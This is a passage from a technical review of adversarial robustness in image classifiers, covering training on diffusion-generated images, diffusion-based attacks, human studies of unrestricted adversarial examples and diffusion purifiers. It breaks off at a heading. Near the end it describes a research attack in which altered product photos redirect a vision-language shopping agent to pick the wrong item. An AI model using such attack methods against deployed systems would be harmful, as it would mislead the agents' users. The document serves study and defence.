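Gowal and colleagues also worked out when training on generated images would be as good as training on unlimited real ones. This holds for a network of limited size if the ordinary classifier that labels the generated images is correct on every realistic image and the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly. If the network's size is unlimited, the generator only needs some chance of producing each realistic image, as long as it never produces images that are adversarial to that classifier. This weaker condition may explain why even blurry images can help.

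No real system meets these conditions. An ordinary WRN-28-10 mislabels about 4% of CIFAR-10 test images, and at that rate a set of 100 million would contain four million wrong labels. The true rate may be lower, because generated images tend to be easier to classify than real ones. Asking the generator for a particular class also produces wrong labels, since the image may not show that class. For their set of one million, Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They didn't filter their larger sets and still got better results with them, so label errors evidently did not cancel the benefit of more images and longer training.

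### Why diffusion images helped more than GAN images

Robustness learned on generated images carries over to real ones if the two sets are similar enough. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a bound on the loss. They define a classifier's robustness, Rob, as the average distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. For any classifier h,

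|Rob(h, generated) − Rob(h, real)| ≤ W,

where W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance by which one would have to move the generated images of each class to make their distribution match that of the real ones. The bound holds because moving an image by some distance changes its distance to the nearest error by no more than that.

W is hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues introduced a substitute called ARC. They train a discriminator to tell real from generated images while an attacker alters both, and record how its accuracy falls towards 50% as the attacker's budget ε grows:

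ARC = ∫ ( discriminator accuracy at ε − ½ ) dε.

If an attacker can confuse the best discriminator with small changes to the images, the two distributions are close. The test needs an attacker because without one, even a four-layer network could identify every tested generator's output with nearly 100% accuracy.

ARC correctly predicted which generators would help most, but the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, did not. Diffusion models helped significantly more than GANs. The theory supports ARC only in part, because W is at least four times ARC but may be much larger. Gowal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing DDPM, an early diffusion model, with two GANs and a variational autoencoder. They found that DDPM's samples covered the real data most closely. Mode collapse in a GAN would leave some of the gaps between training images unfilled.

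Training on GAN images raised accuracy under attack in Rob-GAN. Sehwag and colleagues later trained on diffusion images and raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7.5 points against ℓ∞ attacks and 6.7 points against ℓ2 attacks. Certified accuracy under randomised smoothing rose by 7.6 points.

Generated images that differ from real ones may, however, be better for training than the closest match. In the two-class model, Ouyang and colleagues found that robust error is lowest when the generated classes have averages of c(μ − ε) and −c(μ − ε), where ε is subtracted from every value of μ. They also found that the error keeps falling as c grows, which moves the classes further apart than they are in reality. For an image with two values, if μ is (1.0, 0.3) and ε is 0.2, the best direction is (0.8, 0.1). The classifier should rely even less on the second value because an attacker can cancel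 most of it.

This is consistent with Sehwag and colleagues' theorem, which limits how much robustness a classifier can lose between generated and real images but does not identify the best training set. Ouyang and colleagues apply their result by guiding a diffusion model with a contrastive loss, which pushes the features of different images apart.

### Results from 2021 to 2023

The table lists results that Wang and colleagues compiled for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. WRN-70-16 has 267 million weights, about seven times as many as WRN-28-10.

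| Source | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network without extra data (2020) | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 87.50% | 63.38% |
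| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The same comparison gives 60.60% for a WRN-34-10 by Sehwag and colleagues. For their ℓ2 network, it lists ten million generated images.

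Wang and colleagues obtained their gains mainly by replacing DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. People can't tell the two models' images apart, but EDM has a better FID (1.97 compared with 3.17). With a WRN-28-10, one million images and the same number of epochs in both cases, the switch raised robust accuracy from 60.73% to 63.96%. Image quality may not be the only cause, because each EDM image was labelled with the class the model had been asked to generate, and filtering had removed EDM images that were hard to classify.

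The effect of the number of images is harder to isolate because runs with more images also lasted longer. A WRN-28-10 reached 67.31% with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, and 67.17% with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs. Five runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points, so most of the differences in the table are too large to be due to chance.

### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

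Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven generator settings with FIDs from 35.54 (poor) to 1.65 (very good). With rare exceptions, the networks saw each image only once. They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which can be written as

L = A / N^a + B · (1 + FID)^b / D^d + E · (1 + FID)^e.

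N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects the third. The second and third terms depend on image quality, so poor images slow progress and raise the final loss.

With better images, a developer should also use more of any extra computation to train on more images, and less to enlarge the network. In a separate fit with the worst images, the best use of ten times the computation was a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With good images, it was a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. By following such estimates, Bartoldson and colleagues surpassed the previous best result with 20% less training computation and a network that needs 70% less computation to run. Training their best network took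 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

According to the formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the paper's best run, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. This extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude and can easily be wrong. It also assumes WideResNets and one training method, and a better architecture could change the formula's constants. The formula is more convincing as evidence that simply scaling up the present method is impractical than as a prediction of where accuracy would level off.

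### Attacked images that also fool people

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would also be about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original labels. In one example, the attack changed a picture of a horse so that people no longer called it a horse.

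Such an image is therefore not an adversarial example, but the benchmark still counts it as the classifier's error. If the estimate is right, a network with 74% robust accuracy is about 16 points short of human performance instead of 26.

The problem probably grows as classifiers improve. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that adversarial images fool people more easily when they are made against a robust network. To fool such a network, an attacker may have to change features that people also use. At 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 in every value can blur the difference between two animals.

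The scaling formula and the human study both give about 90%, but this agreement is weak confirmation because the formula was extrapolated a long way and the study used a small sample. They also measure different things. The formula describes what one type of network can learn, while the study estimates how many of the benchmark's labels remain valid.

### Diffusion features as a second training signal

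Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. During adversarial training, the classifier f receives an attacked image x′, while a frozen diffusion model receives a slightly noisy version x_t of the clean image together with its label. An extra term in the loss rewards similar features:

loss = adversarial training loss − λ · cos( P(f_features(x′)), diffusion_features(x_t, label) ).

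P is a small network that translates between the two sets of features, cos measures how closely the features point in the same direction, and λ is 1.2. The diffusion model is needed only during training. The table shows the effect on accuracy under AutoAttack, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. ViT is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Without alignment | With alignment | Gain in points |
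|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 35.72% | 36.27% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 36.52% | 37.43% | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% | 2.08 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% | 0.65 |

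Clean accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 4.6 points. The robustness gains are small but consistent. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain came without generated images, so the features and the images probably provide some of the same information.

In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. With a million generated images, aligning the classifier with this network's features gave a robust accuracy of 62.62%, compared with 64.09% for the diffusion model's features and 63.35% without alignment. Denoising therefore seems to teach a network something useful about the photographs that it doesn't learn from classifying them.

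Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help. Their classifier trained with generated images needed 11 independent directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 for the one trained without them. They suggest this may be because generated images are easier to classify. That would fit Ouyang and colleagues' finding that well-separated classes make better training data, though nobody appears to have tested the two explanations against each other.

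### ImageNet and other datasets

In the ImageNet tests, generated images alone raised ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34% and ViT-B/16's from 51.62% to 54.88%. These are solid gains, but they come from one study, which used about three generated images for every real one, while the largest CIFAR-10 experiments of Wang and colleagues used a thousand. Both ImageNet networks also started from DINOv3, a model already trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

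Wang and colleagues found that on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a WRN-28-10 kept 21.56% accuracy without generated images and 23.40% with a million images from a diffusion model trained only on TinyImageNet. Accuracy rose to 31.30% when the diffusion model was trained on the full ImageNet, and most of that gain probably came from the additional photographs. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, 50 million images from a generator trained without outside data raised accuracy from 56.83% to 64.01%, so the method also works beyond CIFAR.

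More real photographs also help, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data was associated with an attack success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower. This may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more images also tended to be larger. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more data.

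That study used masks, image corruptions and style changes. It did not use gradients or limit pixel changes, so its results provide little evidence about robustness to attacks at 8/255. They do suggest that collecting more data is no substitute for adversarial training.

### Computation

Training and image generation both take a lot of computation, though developers do each only once. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a step of adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Generating the images for Gowal and colleagues' largest dataset took more than 99 days of graphics-card time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Newer diffusion models are much faster (EDM needs only about 20 steps per image), but larger images take more computation to generate.

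### RobustBench and clean accuracy in 2026

Models trained on generated images have dominated the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for years. By early 2023, according to Wang and colleagues, all the top-ranked models without external data used DDPM images. Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench includes no CIFAR-10 model newer than 2024. Its top model, at 75.28%, is a WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, a modification made after training. The underlying network is probably the one Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images, in which case the current record also depends on generated images.

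Training on generated images has also recovered much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Bunzel uses 95.34%, a figure from a closely related network, as the reference clean accuracy for a normally trained WRN-70-16. The 2020 network was about ten points below that, and Wang and colleagues' network, trained with 50 million generated images, is two points below.

A larger gap in clean accuracy remains on CIFAR-100, where an ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches 80.75% and Wang and colleagues' robust version reaches 72.58%. Few results with generated images exist for ImageNet, but robust networks there are on average 8.52 points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same architecture.

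### Other norms and newer attacks

Even with generated images, an adversarially trained classifier's robustness to an attack still depends on the norm used in training. With 50 million generated images, a WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ∞ attacks keeps 69.78% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, compared with 84.86% for one trained against ℓ2 attacks. More generated images usually also improve accuracy against attacks in the norm not used in training, but in Huang and colleagues' ImageNet tests they lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 53.26% to 50.75%. Alignment with diffusion features more than made up for this loss.

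The gap is wider for sparse attacks, which make large changes to a few pixels. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 CIFAR-10 models with new ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest harmful change to each image. Some of these attacks were limited by the ℓ1 norm, the total size of the changes. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 images under their strongest ensembles. Gowal and colleagues' model is probably the one trained on generated images, judging by its score.

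| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | ℓ2 | 39.2% | 73.3% | 34.5% |
| A model trained against ℓ1 attacks | ℓ1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |

The ℓ∞ scores support the method because they barely changed between AutoAttack and the new ensemble. Wang and colleagues' model scored 67.8% under both, and Gowal and colleagues' model scored 66.5% under AutoAttack and 66.7% under the ensemble. Purifiers, by contrast, lost 20 points or more when researchers improved the attacks.

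The rankings are less stable than the scores. Scionis and colleagues also measured accuracy over the whole range of budgets and compared each model with a hypothetical defence that matches the best of the 20 on every image. By this measure, Gowal and colleagues' model ranks first for ℓ∞ attacks with 87.7%, ahead of Wang and colleagues' model with 83.7%. Gowal and colleagues' model is slightly behind at 8/255, so it must do better at other budgets, most likely larger ones. For ℓ2 attacks, it ranks only 16th.

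## How are GANs and diffusion models used to attack classifiers?

Attackers use generative models to compute small perturbations quickly, and to make natural-looking images without a pixel-norm limit. Researchers had used GANs for both by 2018, and most recent work on the second use relies on diffusion models. The newest diffusion attacks cause errors on nearly every image when the attacker has the classifier's gradients, and they often succeed against other classifiers too. It is less clear that their images are valid adversarial examples, because in a study of 346 people, the images from all six attacks tested looked edited.

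### AdvGAN

PGD needs many gradient steps for every image it attacks. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator to do that work in advance. Their system, AdvGAN, takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) in one pass. The generator learns by minimising a loss with three parts:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge.

L_adv falls as the attacked classifier gets closer to giving x + G(x) a wrong label. L_GAN falls as a discriminator gets worse at distinguishing x + G(x) from real images. L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), so a perturbation shorter than c adds nothing to the loss, and a longer one adds more the further it exceeds c. The constants α and β set the balance between the three terms.

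AdvGAN needs the classifier's gradients to train its generator, but not to produce adversarial images afterwards. If the attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's predictions, AdvGAN first trains a copy of the classifier on those predictions, then trains the generator to attack the copy.

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from a public challenge to attack an adversarially trained MNIST network without access to its weights, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The attack was fast and took first place, but the network still classified 92.76% of the attacked images correctly.

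### GAN images with no original

AdvGAN still makes small changes to existing pictures. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without the original picture. They used a GAN that generates images of a requested class y, and searched for a latent code z that minimises

−log f(wrong label | G(z, y)) − λ₁ · log c(y | G(z, y)) + λ₂ · d(z, z₀).

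Here f is the attacked classifier, and c is a second classifier that stands in for a human observer. The first term rewards a wrong answer from f, and the second rewards images that c still assigns to class y. The last term penalises codes that move too far from a random starting point z₀, which keeps the images varied.

The stand-in can also be wrong, so Song and colleagues asked crowd workers to label the generated images. They reported successful attacks on both adversarially trained networks and networks with certified robustness, using images of digits, house numbers and faces. This is consistent with the certificates, because a newly generated image can lie outside the certified radius of every existing image.

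Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, credit this work with introducing unrestricted adversarial examples, but argue that unstable training and mode collapse limit the quality of GAN images. Researchers have since moved to diffusion models. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogue 18 papers that use them to attack image classifiers, alongside a few on language models. Most of the attacks discussed here steer the sampling process, edit the latent code of a real photograph, or use a diffusion model to clean up an ordinary gradient attack.

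### Steering the sampling process

Each reverse step of a diffusion model draws the next image from a normal distribution with some mean μ and variance σ². An attacker can favour images that the classifier f gets wrong by multiplying this density by exp(s · log p_f(wrong label | x)), where s sets the strength. If the log-probability is roughly linear near μ, with gradient g, the product is again a normal distribution with the same variance, but its mean is μ + σ² · s · g. The attacker therefore takes the usual step and adds a small push:

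x_{t−1} = (usual step) + σ_t² · s · ∇ log p_f(wrong label | usual step).

AdvDiff (2024) and ScoreAdv both add classifier gradients during sampling, and ScoreAdv uses this formula. The diffusion model is conditioned on the true class, so in principle it generates a dog while the gradients move the image towards what the classifier labels a cat. The gradients' effect weakens as σ_t shrinks, so the last steps are almost pure denoising, which can remove visible artefacts.

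ScoreAdv can also start from a real photograph. It computes a map of the regions that matter most for the true class and, at each step, blends a noisy copy of the photograph into those regions. The object stays close to the original, while the model generates more of the surroundings. After each complete image, ScoreAdv adjusts the starting noise and repeats the process.

A weakness of this design is that an ordinary classifier is not trained on half-denoised images, so its gradients may be unreliable for much of the denoising process. When Huang and Tang attack image-recognition systems instead of classifiers, they avoid this problem by evaluating the one-step estimate of the clean image.

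ScoreAdv can also overcount its successes, because its algorithm accepts every image that the classifier assigns to the chosen wrong label. If the push has turned the dog into a cat, the classifier is right, but the algorithm records a successful attack.

### Editing the latent code of a photograph

Many image generators run the diffusion process on a compressed code, with an encoder to produce the code from an image and a decoder to turn it back. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, an attacker can run it approximately in reverse and find the noise z_T from which it would reproduce a given photograph. The attack then works as follows:

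1. Encode the photograph and run the sampler in reverse to obtain z_T.
2. Add a change δ to z_T, denoise the result and decode it into an image.
3. Compute the classifier's loss on that image and the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
4. Update δ so that the loss rises, keep it within a set limit, and repeat.

ACA, from *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (2023), uses this design. It limits changes to the latent code but lets the pixels change by any amount. To save memory, ACA doesn't differentiate through the denoising steps. It takes the gradient at the end of denoising and multiplies it by a constant, a shortcut similar to BPDA.

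Two attacks are called DiffAttack. Kang and colleagues' version breaks diffusion purifiers, while Jianqi Chen and colleagues' version (2023) edits latent codes to attack ordinary classifiers. Chen's version uses the diffusion model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other and to the words of a text description. It disrupts the relations between the picture and the words, and preserves the picture's structure by keeping the relations within it close to their original values.

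### Cleaning up a gradient attack

Diff-PGD, from *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), starts from PGD in pixel space. Before it computes the loss, it cleans the current image in essentially the same way as DiffPure. If P stands for this operation, each step is

x_new = Project( x_old + s · sign(∇L(f(P(x_old)), y)) ),

and the attack outputs P(x) at the end. Ordinary PGD noise looks unnatural because nothing in its objective discourages it. Here P removes changes that don't fit a natural image, so the attack can rely only on changes that survive.

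Diff-PGD therefore solves the same problem as an attacker who differentiates through a diffusion purifier, but it outputs the cleaned image, which is only an intermediate result for that attacker.

### Success on other classifiers

Most of these papers measure transfer, which is how often an image computed with one classifier, the source model, also fools others whose gradients the attacker cannot see. The table gives results on ImageNet. The averages for TAIGen and its rival are calculated from the published rates for seven other networks.

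| Attack | Source model | Success on the source | Average on other models | Best rival, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreAdv (2025) | ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 51.2% | AdvDiff, 49.7% |
| APA (2025) | ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 88.0% | ACA, 59.5% |
| TAIGen (2025) | ResNet-34 | 68.8% | 79.1% | AdaMSI-FGM, 55.8% |
| IDATA (2026) | ResNet-50 | 97.7% | 62.7% | DiffAttack, 60.9% |

The rows use different target models and images, so each rate can be compared only with the rival's rate in the same row. Some of the errors would have occurred without an attack. The target models misclassified 6.8% of unaltered images on average in the APA tests, and 10.6% in the IDATA tests.

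Diffusion attacks transfer better than plain gradient attacks. In the ScoreAdv comparison, PGD succeeded on 94.4% of images against its source model but on an average of only 23.8% against other models. One likely reason is that PGD exploits details specific to one network, while a diffusion model makes larger and more coherent changes that affect many networks.

### APA

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two aims of a latent attack, resemblance to the original photograph and misclassification, because an attacker who optimises for both together can always succeed more often by giving up resemblance. Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA) first trains a small set of extra weights on the photograph, so that the diffusion model reproduces it even when its latent code is disturbed.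 APA then searches for a change to the code that causes misclassification.

The search also pushes the image towards misclassification in each of the last ten denoising steps, and averages gradients over intermediate images so that the attack overfits the source model less. Together these changes raised the average success rate on other models from 48.3% to 75.3%. Replacing ACA's gradient shortcut with exact gradients raised it to 88.0%, so accurate gradients matter here as much as they do in attacks on purifiers.

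A variant of APA changes the internal code for the text description instead of the one for the image. It succeeded less often, at 62.1%, but its images stayed closer to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.09, compared with 0.23 for the main version and 0.37 for ACA. All three distances exceed the limit of 0.05 that Kassis and colleagues set for their low-frequency attack.

### TAIGen

*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is designed for speed. It perturbs the image during only 3 to 20 denoising steps, chosen near the point where the diffusion model settles the image's main content. It protects the regions of the red channel that the diffusion model attends to, and uses a map of the classifier's sensitive regions for the green and blue channels. Attacking an ImageNet image takes 12 seconds, or 6.6 if the attack stops at the first success, compared with a published figure of 125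 seconds for ACA.

TAIGen's success rates are harder to interpret. With ResNet-34 as the source, it succeeded on 68.8% of images against that network, but on 94.2% against ShuffleNet and 96.4% against SqueezeNet, two small networks whose gradients it didn't have. It may be degrading images in a way that causes weak classifiers in general to make mistakes. Results for images that the diffusion model reconstructed without an attack would show whether this is the case, but the comparison doesn't include them.

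The image-quality figures for TAIGen suggest that its images exceed the ℓ∞ bound that Roy and colleagues say they satisfy. PSNR, a measure of pixel error, must be at least 36.1 decibels if no pixel value moves by more than 4/255. With the budget set to 4/255, their face images averaged between 28.4 and 30.8 decibels. A PSNR of 28.4 corresponds to a typical error of almost 10/255. Even reconstruction without an attack gave only 32.2. If PSNR compares the final image with the original photograph, as it usually does, TAIGen belongs with the unrestricted attacks.

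### IDATA

*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed to compute exact gradients. It runs two copies of the image's code through the diffusion model, linked so that each step can be undone exactly. The attack can therefore reconstruct intermediate states when it needs them instead of storing them, which cuts peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

IDATA also changes only the smooth, low-frequency part of the code. Pan and colleagues say this restriction improves transfer, but in their own component test it lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%. It did reduce the LPIPS distance from 0.159 to 0.138.

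Across four source models, IDATA beat its closest rival by only 0.8 to 1.8 points when attacking networks other than the source. Its main advantage over ACA is that it alters images far less, with an LPIPS distance of 0.133 against 0.378 when ResNet-50 is the source. The attack minimises LPIPS directly, which partly explains the low score. The comparison does not include APA. With ResNet-50 as the source in both papers, APA succeeded on 75.6% of images against a ViT-B transformer and IDATA on 53.7%, though APA also changed the images more.

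### Success on defended classifiers

Jiang and colleagues tested twelve defended systems with adversarial images made using an undefended ViT-B. The average success rate was 70.2% for APA, 57.5% for ACA, and 31.7% for their own momentum version of Diff-PGD.

APA's large lead over older methods nearly disappears on an adversarially trained ViT-B. APA had its lowest success rate there, 42.1%, while ACA reached 51.1% and SemanticAdv, a simple 2018 attack that shifts an image's hue and saturation, reached 38.9%. This exception is easy to miss in the average, because three of the twelve defences are Inception networks from an early form of adversarial training and six only preprocess the image.

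DiffPure gave almost no protection against APA, even though the attacker had not accounted for the purifier. APA succeeded on 72.5% of images against one of the Inception networks alone and 71.2% with DiffPure in front of it. Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they placed DiffPure in front of their source model. IDATA's success rate fell from 96.4% to 89.6%, while that of DI-FGSM, a pixel-based attack, fell from 100% to 47.6%. These results fit Kassis and colleagues' finding that smooth changes pass through purifiers.

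### What makes an unrestricted example valid

A norm bound gives at least a rough assurance that an image still shows what it did before. Without one, somebody has to check. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose a definition that makes the requirements explicit. The original image x must have exactly one correct label, and the classifier must get it right. An altered image x′ is then an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

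- people most often give x′ the same label as x;
- the classifier gives x′ a different label;
- |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks.

The last condition compares altered images with the collection they came from, not with an ideal photograph, so an altered image may be blurred or badly lit, as many ImageNet pictures are. The definition excludes images generated from scratch, such as those of Song and colleagues, because they have no original.

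The rating condition goes beyond the usual definition of an adversarial example. It matters because researchers often use "imperceptible" and "natural" as if they meant the same thing.

### What 346 people saw

Fazlija and colleagues tested the last condition on three colour-based and three diffusion-based attacks. They attacked a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants first had to pass colour vision and comprehension tests, and the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

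To test whether an attack was invisible, the researchers used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference larger than Δ can be ruled out. They set Δ at 0.2 points, based on how much the ratings of real images varied between groups in their first three experiments. An ordinary significance test could not show that an attack is invisible, since it might find no difference only because the study was too small.

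| Attack | Type | Success on the classifier | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (Chen) | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

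No attack came close to passing the equivalence test. Failing the test does not by itself prove a difference, but the smallest gap was more than five times the permitted margin. AdvPP, which samples images that are likely to cause an error and close in meaning to the original, was the least noticeable attack and the least successful. NCF, which recolours parts of the picture, was the most noticeable and the most successful.

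The diffusion attacks altered images in different ways. DiffAttack often smoothed textures unnaturally or garbled written text, and AdvPP deformed backgrounds. ACA produced effectively new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals.

Participants in the study were looking for modifications, which people seldom do when they glance at a photograph, and this probably made the edits easier to see. The attacks may also have needed larger changes to fool the robust classifier than they would to fool an ordinary one. Fazlija and colleagues found almost no correlation between how real an image looked and how many of four ordinary classifiers it also misled. Those images were made to fool the robust network, though, so the test can't show how visible an attack on an ordinary network would be.

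### GPT-4o and automatic scores as substitutes

Having people rate the images from one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could do it for about $5. GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real images as real. It flagged between 88.7% and 94.7% of the images from DiffAttack and the three colour attacks as modified, but only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. On average, it rated AdvPP's images as closer to "real", while people rated them as closer to "modified". GPT-4o can therefore reject clumsy attacks cheaply, but images it rates as real may still look modified to people.

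Automatic image-quality scores did worse at matching human judgements. A combined ranking from eight such scores put NCF first, although people found its images the most obviously edited. TOPIQ, the best of 15 measures that compare an image with its original, rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings. Papers on new attacks, including those on APA and IDATA, use such scores as evidence that their images look natural.

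### Edited images and changed labels

An image that looks edited can still expose a real failure in the classifier. If an attack turns a green lizard red, people notice the colour but still see a lizard, so a classifier that calls it something else is wrong. The visible edit may not matter to someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter, but it does if a person reviews the image.

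A change in an image's true label is a more serious problem, because the image is then no longer an adversarial example, however natural it looks. The SCOOTER ratings do not measure this, since participants judged whether images looked modified, not what they showed. The concern is greatest for ACA, whose images differ most from their originals.

Published success rates for these attacks are therefore upper limits. If an attack changes the classifier's prediction on 88% of images and, for illustration, people still give the original label to 80% of those, the valid success rate is about 70%. Even small pixel changes can make people stop giving an image its original label, as Bartoldson and colleagues found with images that had fooled their best network. Song and colleagues had crowd workers label the images, which is a better check for this problem than the similarity scores in later papers.

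### Training on unrestricted examples

Adversarial training against small pixel changes seems to give some protection from diffusion attacks. ACA succeeded on 88.3% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 in the APA tests, but on 42.8% against the adversarially trained one in the SCOOTER study. Part of the difference may arise because SCOOTER used only photographs that the adversarially trained network classified correctly with the highest confidence.

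There is much less evidence on training with unrestricted examples. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used a generator to alter coarse, medium and fine features of training images so that the images caused errors. They reported better robustness to attacks not used in training. Jalal and colleagues got their MNIST gains with a related method, but tested it only against PGD. The main experiments on APA, TAIGen and IDATA measure how well the attacks work, and do not retrain a classifier on the images they produce.

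Computation is one obstacle to using these attacks in adversarial training. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. At 125 seconds each, attacking all of them once with ACA would take about five years on one graphics card, and TAIGen's fastest setting would take 98 days. Adversarial training would normally take longer still, because it repeats the attack as the network changes. The trainer also has to know the true label of every altered image, because a wrong label could teach the classifier to call a cat a dog.

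## Do diffusion defences work outside image benchmarks?

Diffusion purifiers can protect systems other than image classifiers, but they have lost much of that protection in tests where the attacker knew about them. Researchers have run such tests on AI agents that read web pages and on detectors of fake speech, but apparently not on the main purifiers for text. In these settings, a correct answer may depend on small print or faint traces of speech synthesis, which a purifier can easily destroy. This problem is less visible on CIFAR-10. The defender also has to trust the diffusion model, which may have been trained on the wrong kind of data or contain a backdoor.

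### Agents that read web pages

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some AI agents use one to read a screenshot and decide what to do next, so anyone who can place a picture on the page can try to redirect the agent. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, using a mock web shop and an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with public weights. Each page is 960 by 540 pixels and shows five products. The agent has to pick the product named in the search box, and the attacker alters the photo of a wrong product so that the agent picks it instead.

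The attacker can change each colour value by up to 64 of 255 levels, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. These changes are visible, but two annotators recognised the altered products at least as accurately as the clean ones. Without a defence, the attacks redirected the agent on 43 of 60 pages.

The diffusion model that Lin and colleagues used works on images of 256 by 256 pixels. Earlier purifiers shrink larger inputs to that size, which would leave each product photo in the shop about 47 pixels wide and 83 high. Lin and colleagues split the page into tiles instead:

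1. Cut the page into squares of 256 by 256 pixels, each starting 224 pixels after the previous one, so that neighbours overlap by 32 pixels.
2. Add noise to every tile and denoise it.
3. Put the tiles back together, blending them gradually where they overlap.
4. Give the full-size page to the agent.

### The price in clean accuracy

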